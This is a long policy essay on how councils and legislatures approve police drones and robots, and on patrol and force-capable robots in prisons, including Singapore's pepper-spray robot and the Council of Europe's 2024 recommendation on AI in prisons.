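Police can consult the public without a law requiring it, as they did in Chula Vista. The department there set up a drone committee in 2015, nearly three years before its first drone flight to an emergency call. By its own account, it talked to residents and the local press, held a public forum and invited comments through its website. It now publishes a map of its flights with the reason for each one.

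Disputes over police surveillance continued after the consultation. The city set up a privacy task force after residents learned in 2020 that police had shared number-plate data with immigration agencies. The police also fought a newspaper publisher in court to keep drone videos secret, and in 2023 an appeals court ruled that the police could not withhold all the videos as a class. In 2024 the magazine Wired analysed nearly 10,000 flights and found that people in poorer neighbourhoods were much more exposed to the drones. Wired could not find a stated purpose or a related emergency call for about one flight in ten.

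Wired could do this because Chula Vista published its flight records, which many departments don't. But the residents had only given advice, so police could still have launched the drones if most residents had opposed them in 2017.

### State laws cover drones better than ground robots

State legislatures have mainly dealt with armed drones. By 2017, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures, Nevada, North Carolina, Oregon, Vermont and Wisconsin had banned anyone from using an armed drone, and Maine and Virginia had banned police from doing so. North Dakota bans only lethal weapons on police drones. Minnesota banned all weapons on them in 2020. Illinois added the most explicit rule in 2023, barring police drones from carrying firearms, chemical irritants, projectiles that strike without piercing, or any other weapon, lethal or not.

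These laws don't cover ground robots. Maine's legislature banned armed police drones in 2015, but the ban covered only aircraft, so it didn't apply three years later when police there used a ground robot to bomb a man's home.

In 2023, Massachusetts state senator Michael Moore and representative Lindsay Sabadosa introduced a bill to ban making, selling or operating a robot or drone with a mounted weapon, and using a robot to threaten or harass someone. The ACLU of Massachusetts and Boston Dynamics both supported it. The bill would exempt the armed forces and still let bomb squads destroy explosives. It would also require police to get a warrant to send a robot onto private property where an officer would need one to enter. The bill did not pass in its first session, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. It does not appear to have become law.

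In New York, state senator Jessica Ramos has sponsored the Protect Our Privacy Act, which is mainly about surveillance. It would keep police drones away from protests and require warrants for many other flights, but it does not appear to have passed. A New York City bill against armed robots, which Human Rights Watch supported in 2021, failed to become law.

Few state rules were written for unarmed robots that patrol pavements. California's AB 481 comes closest to a general approval system, but its wording may not cover robots without a remote pilot.

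### What people tell pollsters

Surveys suggest that Americans' support for police machines depends on the task. In June 2012 Monmouth University asked 1,708 adults about drones. Eighty percent supported using them for search and rescue and 67% for tracking down runaway criminals, but only 23% for issuing speeding tickets. The poll is old, and few people had seen a police drone at the time. But its pattern fits the later votes, since San Francisco's supervisors banned deadly robots and kept the ones that inspect dangerous places.

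People are less sure about surveillance. In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about widespread police use of facial recognition. Forty-six percent thought it would be a good idea for society, 27% thought it would be a bad one, and 27% weren't sure. A council therefore can't safely assume that residents have a settled view, whether or not they attend its hearing.

Neither survey asked about a robot that uses force or patrols by itself. A useful survey would describe one machine and change one detail at a time, such as whether it carries a Taser, whether an officer controls it, or whether it would patrol the respondent's own street. It would also need extra respondents from the neighbourhoods with the most police, because a national sample of 1,000 would include too few of these residents to report their answers separately.

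### Whether councils just ratify what police ask for

The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker group, campaigned against San Francisco's policy. In the ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate*, it reports that officials in both conservative counties and liberal cities across California rarely limit what police request unless residents organise against it. It says these officials approve policies that don't meet the law's minimum requirements. It also says police prefer rules about which commander may authorise a weapon to rules about when anyone may use it.

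The group gives no figures, and campaigners have a reason to believe that campaigns decide the result. But San Francisco's first vote closely fits its account. After a committee had reviewed the policy and the board had debated it for two hours, eight of 11 supervisors approved the power the police wanted, with conditions that left it largely intact. Five of them changed their votes within a week, amid public anger.

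San Diego's council created a privacy board in 2022 to review surveillance technology. The next year the board advised against a police plan for cameras and plate readers on street lights, but the council approved the plan anyway. As in San Francisco, police and their allies were also able to change the approval law itself, which the council loosened in 2024.

Officials may also approve a machine without knowing what it does. *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (2019), by Meg Young, Michael Katell and Peaks Krafft, examined Seattle's 2017 surveillance ordinance and similar laws in five other cities. It found that the procedures produced detailed descriptions of the technology and gave the public a way to comment. But in some notable cases, city employees didn't recognise that a system under review relied on algorithms or machine learning. A council that gets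 such a description of a patrol robot might debate its cameras without asking whether software or a person decides where it goes.

Counting only famous votes would make councils look much stricter with police than they are. The San Francisco and Minneapolis votes made news because they were dramatic, while a council that renews a drone policy in four minutes gets no coverage. The cases that went against the police therefore don't refute the charge that councils are too lenient.

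A refusal rate, on the other hand, would understate the effect of approval laws, because police can drop a request before the vote, as Oakland's did with the shotguns. Suppose a county's police forces consider 30 new machines in a year. They give up on ten because they don't want to defend them at a hearing, and councils approve 19 of the other 20. The refusal rate is 5%, but the approval law has stopped 11 of the 30 machines. Researchers would need the police's early drafts and internal emails to find the ten dropped requests. They would also have to compare each policy police first proposed with the version that passed, since a council can restrict a robot without rejecting it.

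On this evidence, the charge is probably right about routine requests but wrong about armed robots. Councils seem to approve most unarmed equipment, sometimes with useful conditions, as Los Angeles did with its robot dog. The Minneapolis council was an exception and refused an unarmed machine, but by a single vote and in a city with an unusually bitter recent history with its police. Both attempts to get lethal robots approved under AB 481 failed once the public heard about them.

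If approval laws depend on opposition to work, they will work worst in places where nobody has time to read a 100-page equipment policy. Legislators could partly make up for this by requiring two votes, at least a month apart, on any robot that can hurt people, so that news of the first vote has time to spread. They could also pay someone independent of the police to write the case against each request, and post it beside the policy. In San Francisco, volunteers did that work for months before most of the supervisors listened.

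## Robots in prisons, and who speaks for prisoners

San Francisco's supervisors dropped the idea of using deadly robots after residents protested outside City Hall. Prisoners can't protest there, and they can't walk away from a robot. They depend on staff for meals, medicine and a way out of the cell in a fire. Few outsiders see how staff treat them, and many prisoners have lost the right to vote. Prison services usually choose their own equipment. California's approval law does cover the county sheriffs who run its jails, but people held there can't attend the approval hearings.

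These conditions also make prisons attractive places to test machines. When South Korea tested robot guards, Yirka suspected in *Robot guards being tested in South Korea* (2012) that the government was using prisoners to develop its robotics industry because they could not object. Fixed cameras connected to a computer could have done most of the work.

### Robots that patrol and report

The South Korean trial took place at a prison in Pohang in 2012. It involved three robots, was due to last a month and cost a little over $750,000. The robots stood 1.5 metres tall and moved on four wheels, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. They could patrol set areas between the cells by themselves and analyse prisoners' behaviour for signs of trouble, but they could not intervene. When a robot detected a problem, it alerted the guards, who could talk to prisoners through it or steer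 it with an iPad. The Asian Forum of Corrections, which ran the trial, hoped later models would frisk prisoners.

It isn't clear what the trial found, but it doesn't seem to have produced a model for others to copy. Fourteen years later, an engineer on Singapore's prison robot said one difficulty was having no similar system to refer to, according to Berita Harian's *Tiga robot mula buat rondaan di penjara dari Okt dalam fasa percubaan* (2026).

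Craig Owens, the sheriff of Cobb County, Georgia, believed his jail was the first in the United States to use robots when it unveiled three in October 2024. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia jail welcomes state-of-the-art robots to security team* (2024), they were nearly six feet tall and navigated by themselves, with an operator for complex tasks. The manufacturer, DEKA, lent them for 90 days at no charge. Deputies planned to use them for patrols and headcounts, and Newell's *‘Hello, nice to meet you’* reported that they could also detect a prisoner who wasn't breathing. 95.5 WSB's *Cobb County Sheriff rolls out new sentry robots to patrol county jail* noted that they had room for later additions such as "non-lethal suppression equipment", so a county could accept a free robot for headcounts and later equip it to use force on prisoners. It is unclear whether the jail kept the robots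 after the trial.

Russia began piloting patrol robots in two penal colonies in the Samara region in April 2026. The robots patrol alone or under an operator's control and automatically record breaches of prison rules, according to CNews' *В России тестируется робот-патрульный, который будет следить за заключенными* (2026). The prison service said the tests had produced objective data, but CNews reports no figures.

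Machines bought for a jail can end up watching people outside it. In Fulton County, Georgia, deputies fly a new drone from the jail's roof to catch people who use drones to deliver contraband. Sheriff Patrick Labat counted almost 300 drone flights over the jail in the first half of 2025. The deputies' drone can reach a security breach within 85 seconds, and Cruz (2026) reported in *Georgia jail uses drones to block dangerous deliveries to inmates* that it can fly anywhere within four miles. Labat eventually wants 19 drones around the county, partly to check that registered sex offenders are where they should be.

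### Plans for robots that do more

Some proposals go well beyond patrols. The digital-rights group EFF analysed a patent held by Global Tel\*Link, an American company that sells phone services to prisons. The patent describes a robot that could take prisoners' shopping orders, identify them by face or fingerprint, and monitor them for "events of interest", such as a particular word or movement. It could then use an electric shock, rubber projectiles, gas or its own body against a prisoner, either autonomously or on an operator's command. EFF worried that software might mistake a hug for an attack, or treat a prisoner sweeping the floor as armed. The company wouldn't tell EFF whether it planned to build the robot, and the patent alone doesn't show that it did.

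Delinia Lewis, the associate warden of a women's prison in Chino, California, would like robots to hand out medicine, deliver meals to cells, and search cells and packages, especially for fentanyl. Lewis told The Marshall Project's *From Surveillance to Robot Guards* that California is losing prison staff at a record rate. Lewis had direct experience of the shortage, but also a financial interest in the idea, because Lewis was forming a business to make such robots.

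In Britain, companies have suggested using robots to contain offenders, according to the Prisoners' Advice Service's *MEASURES PROPOSED TO ENABLE A ‘TECH-LED APPROACH TO JUSTICE’* (2025). No British prison appears to be testing robots. The government's plans, set out in the Ministry of Justice's *AI to stop prison violence before it happens*, are for software that predicts which prisoners will be violent and uncovers secret messages.

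### Singapore's robot with pepper spray

Singapore has gone furthest in giving a prison robot the means to use force. In September 2026 the Singapore Prison Service (2026) presented PROTECT, a robot that patrols set routes by itself and streams video and sound to a control room. If prisoners fight, an officer there can send the robot to them and give orders through its loudspeaker. If the prisoners don't comply, the officer can set off a loud acoustic device, a dazzling light or a spray of irritant.

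The robot weighs 510 kilograms, and its spray reaches five metres and lasts about 20 seconds. At a demonstration, it knocked a plastic chair aside before spraying water at two officers playing prisoners. The Straits Times' *Robots to be deployed to stop fights in Singapore prisons* reported that it couldn't yet detect an incident and act on it alone. Its AI only recognises people and helps it get round obstacles. It therefore patrols fairly autonomously but has no autonomy in using force.

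Requiring an officer's command doesn't settle when the spray is justified. The prison service describes it as a response, where necessary, to prisoners who disobey lawful instructions. The United Nations' minimum rules for prisons, known as the Nelson Mandela Rules, allow force against active or passive physical resistance to a lawful order, but no more than is strictly necessary. Suppose two men are fighting in a walled yard and the robot orders everyone to lie down. A third man, who is partly deaf, stays on his feet. An officer in the yard would probably work out why, but an officer watching on a screen may think the man is about to join in. Even if the officer aims only at the fighters, the spray may drift over people who have obeyed and can't leave.

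Assaults in the service's prisons rose from 54.4 per 10,000 prisoners in 2024 to 76.7 in 2025, an increase of 41%, but the trial is too small to show whether robots reduce them. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *三台监狱巡逻监管机器人下月起试用 可远程喷刺激性喷雾应对冲突*, the trial puts one robot in each of three prisons from October 2026 until January 2027, and only while prisoners are in the yard. If each prison held 1,000 people, the 2025 rate would produce about eight assaults across all three over four months, some of them indoors, so a fall to four could easily be due to chance.

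Singapore's trial could show how readily officers use the spray. In a trial of Tasers in English prisons, only 20 specialist staff carried the weapons. They deployed them in five incidents over nine months and never fired, according to the Prisoners' Advice Service's *TASERS ULTIMATELY NEVER FIRED DURING FIRST NINE MONTHS OF PRISON TRIAL*. Those officers had to go to the incident in person, whereas a robot brings a weapon into the yard during routine exercise. If Singapore's officers also rarely use the spray, that would be some evidence against the fear that distance makes it too easy to use force.

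### A fence that kills and a beam that burns

Prisons used machines to apply force long before they had robots. In 1993, California switched on a lethal electrified fence at Calipatria State Prison, and later installed such fences at many other prisons. The fence carries several thousand volts and stands between two ordinary fences, so nobody is likely to touch it by accident. It let the state save money by removing guards from most of the watchtowers. It also killed birds, so the state put up netting to protect them.

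The electric fence isn't a robot, because it doesn't move or process anything. Officials made the decision to kill for every future escape when they turned on the current, so nobody makes it at the moment of contact. A guard in a tower can at least consider whether an escaping prisoner is dangerous enough to shoot, as the UN's Basic Principles require. The fence would kill anyone who touched it, whether a murderer, a shoplifter or someone having a psychotic episode.

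Lethal electric fences can kill prisoners without any human judgment, and someone who wants robots to use force could argue that society has already accepted this. But the fence is a better precedent for a fixed barrier than for an armed patrol, because its position and effect never change and a prisoner can stay alive by keeping away from it. A robot can follow a prisoner into a corner, and whether it uses force may depend on how software or an operator interprets a gesture. The fence may also be a warning, since officials could defend it as a way to save on guards.

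The second precedent, the Assault Intervention Device, had an operator. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department presented it on August 20, 2010. The device, a smaller version of a military weapon made by Raytheon, fired an invisible beam that heated the skin to a depth of 1/64 of an inch and hurt so much that people jumped out of the way within three seconds. The department planned to mount it near the ceiling of a unit for about 65 prisoners, according to NBC Los Angeles' *New “Laser” Weapon Debuts in LA County Jail*.

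The sheriff's argument was much like Singapore's. There had been almost 400 fights at the jail complex the year before, and deputies usually had to wait for reinforcements before they could break one up. According to Fox News' *la jail introduces new nonlethal laser beam*, the beam let a deputy respond at once using a joystick in the command centre. If that ended a fight before someone's head hit the floor, three seconds of pain might be justified.

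Within a week the ACLU (2010) wrote to Sheriff Lee Baca to object. It said a wrong power setting had left five airmen with lasting burns during Air Force tests. It also cited the physicist Juergen Altmann, who found that the military version could cause permanent injury or death unless something reliably stopped the operator from firing at the same person again. Without such a safeguard, the person's safety would depend on the deputy's restraint, and the ACLU had documented a long history of violence by deputies in those jails. A prisoner in a locked unit also has less room to get out of the way than a protester facing the military version.

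One prisoner later sued, alleging that deputies had fired the beam at him and others, according to Courthouse News' *Man Says L.A. Jailers Shot Him With Heat Ray*. It isn't clear whether the department completed its planned six-month trial.

### What happens to the hours saved

Nearly everyone who promotes prison robots says they will free staff for better work. Edwin Tong, Singapore's second minister for home affairs, said at the opening of a $100 million robotics centre that robots could check prison yards while officers concentrated on rehabilitation. Singapore also wants humanoid robots to search cells, and plans to have them working beside officers by 2028 (Sun, 2026, *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028*). Russia's prison service lists reducing staff workload among its aims (Lenta.ru, 2026, *В российских колониях начали работать роботы-патрульные*). In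 South Korea, however, one of the main purposes was to cut manpower costs, and staff hours cut to save money can't be spent on rehabilitation.

Suppose a wing holds 60 prisoners, and officers go to each door four times a day with meals or medicine, spending 20 seconds there each time. A robot that took over these rounds would save officers 80 minutes a day. They could use that time for four 20-minute conversations, so that each prisoner had one about every two weeks. That might be worth more to prisoners than the brief contact they get when an officer hands over a tray. If the prison cut staff instead, each prisoner would lose four brief contacts a day and get nothing in return.

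Those contacts matter most to people in isolation. The Nelson Mandela Rules define solitary confinement as 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact, and forbid it for more than 15 days in a row. Passing someone a meal tray may not count as meaningful contact, but it gives an officer the chance to notice a swollen jaw or a torn sheet. A robot might be programmed to detect some of these signs and could check at any hour, but it would be less able to find out why a prisoner had stopped eating.

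Some prison officers taunt prisoners, beat them or demand sex. A machine that delivers insulin won't withhold it out of spite, and a woman whom a guard has abused may prefer a robot to search her cell. These are good reasons to let prisoners choose a robot for some tasks, but not to remove human staff for prisoners who would rather deal with a person.

A robot with a microphone also threatens the privacy of conversations. Lawsuits in several states accused the prison phone company Securus of recording calls between prisoners and their lawyers. Securus settled some of the suits and denied recording protected calls on purpose. A patrol robot could accidentally record a prisoner talking with a visiting lawyer if it was outside their room.

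Robots may also distract from the causes of violence. Pia Sinha, head of the British charity the Prison Reform Trust, made this point about Tasers in *PRT comment* (2025). Sinha accepted that they might help restore order in extreme situations, but blamed the violence on unsafe conditions, poor mental health and a lack of purposeful activity. Singapore's prison service likewise attributes its rise in assaults partly to an influx of young and unconvicted prisoners who have trouble adjusting, a problem robots wouldn't solve even if they stopped some assaults.

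### The Council of Europe's rules

The most detailed international standard on the subject is the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5 of the Committee of Ministers to member States*, a non-binding text that European governments adopted on October 9, 2024. It covers AI in prisons and probation, including systems that affect physical surroundings, so it applies to robots that use AI.

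Prison services should use AI only when strictly necessary, and to assist staff, not replace them. The technology should preserve good relations between staff and prisoners, because these help people to change their behaviour. If a decision based on AI affects someone's rights, that person should be able to complain and have a human review it. Independent evaluators should examine the systems regularly. Applied to robots, the rules would work roughly as follows:

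| Use | What the recommendation implies |
|---|---|
| Patrols and headcounts | Acceptable if strictly necessary and if staff stay |
| Delivering meals | Acceptable if prisoners still have regular face-to-face contact with staff |
| Medical checks | Acceptable as a help, but not as a replacement for care in person |
| Locking someone up for longer because of a risk score | A professional must make the decision |
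| Spraying or shocking a prisoner | Apparently forbidden |

The last row depends on the statement in rule 15 that the use of AI should "under no circumstances" cause intentional physical or mental harm or suffering. Pepper spray works by making people suffer, so a literal reading would rule out a robot like Singapore's. A prison service could reply that the officer caused the pain and the AI only drove the robot to the scene. The recommendation doesn't settle this. It also doesn't cover machines that don't use AI, so a prison could avoid the rule by having an officer steer an armed robot with a joystick. Banning weapons on all prison robots would close both gaps.

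The right to human review has limited value here, since a reviewer can cancel a punishment but can't undo a burn. The recommendation also didn't apply to any of the robot trials described above, because the United States, South Korea and Singapore don't belong to the Council of Europe and Russia was expelled in 2022.

Prisoners also have only a small part in the rules. Rule 16 calls on governments to consult prison and probation services about what technology staff need for security, but doesn't mention consulting prisoners. The commentary in an earlier draft, *DRAFT COMMITTEE OF MINISTERS RECOMMENDATION CM/REC(2023)XX* (Klarin, Puolakka and Miró Llinares, 2023), counted prisoners among the "users" of AI and said prisons should tell them when AI was watching them or influencing decisions in their case. Telling prisoners about a robot is useful, but it doesn't give them a say in whether the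 prison should have one.

### Who could speak for prisoners

Governments often consult the companies that sell the equipment. The Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2025) lists who attended a British meeting on justice technology in May 2025. More than two dozen companies were there, including Google, Palantir and Serco, along with ministers and officials. The list also includes Nacro, a charity that works with people who have been in prison, but no prisoners' group or inspectorate.

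Courts have the most power to protect prisoners, because they can order a prison to stop a practice. In Los Angeles, a court had appointed the ACLU to monitor the county's jails, and ACLU lawyers represented almost 20,000 people held there. Yet the ACLU of Southern California complained that the sheriff had not consulted it about the heat beam, as he had on other matters. It learned about the device from a press conference, too late to prevent the purchase.

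American law also makes it hard for prisoners to sue over force. They must first go through the prison's own complaints procedure. A convicted prisoner must then usually show that an officer used force "maliciously and sadistically", the Supreme Court's test in *Whitley v. Albers* (1986) and *Hudson v. McMillian* (1992). Someone awaiting trial need only show that the force was objectively unreasonable, under *Kingsley v. Hendrickson* (2015). If a robot sprayed two men in the same jail yard, one convicted and one awaiting trial, only the second might have a good case. Because a robot acting by itself can't act with malice, the convicted man would have to show that the officials who deployed it had a guilty state of mind, which is much harder if they relied on a manufacturer's assurances. Legislators could fix this by applying the objective test to all force by machines.

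Inspectors can act before anyone is hurt. England's prison inspectorate visits without warning, speaks to prisoners in private and publishes its findings. In the worst cases the justice secretary must respond publicly within 28 days. But the inspectorate can't order a prison to change anything, and many American states have no comparable body. An ombudsman investigates individual complaints, and so is better at discovering that a robot sprayed the wrong prisoner than at deciding whether the prison should have bought the robot.

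Prisoner councils, whose members are often elected, know things that nobody else does, such as which corner of the yard a robot can't see. The European Prison Rules encourage prisoners to discuss their general conditions with the authorities. But a council member who criticises a robot depends on the staff who like it, and a gang may control the council. Former prisoners can speak more freely, though their knowledge goes out of date.

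Legislatures have the clearest authority to set limits on prison robots, but they have little incentive to do so for people who can't vote. Maine and Vermont are the only American states that let all prisoners vote. The census generally counts prisoners where they are held, so in many states they add to the population of a district whose representative doesn't need their support but may need the votes of the prison's staff.

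These bodies could divide the work, since none is enough alone. A legislature should decide whether prison robots may use force and how much human contact each prisoner must have, because it can bind every prison and pay for the staff. An inspectorate could check each robot before a prison tries it and suspend its use if it causes harm. Courts would award compensation to people injured by a robot.

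Medical research offers a model for giving prisoners a direct say. Doctors once tested drugs and chemicals on American prisoners, who had little freedom to refuse. Since 1978, federal rules have required any ethics board reviewing government-funded health research on prisoners to include a prisoner or someone qualified to represent prisoners. Most of the board's other members must have no ties to the prison. A sheriff who tries out three borrowed robots for 90 days is also experimenting on prisoners, but the rules generally don't cover such product trials.

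A similar board for robots would need to see the plan before the machines arrived, talk to prisoners without staff present during the trial, and have the power to end it. It would also need to publish where the trial was held. Singapore's prison service has declined to name the three prisons involved, so outsiders can't tell which prisoners to ask about the robot.
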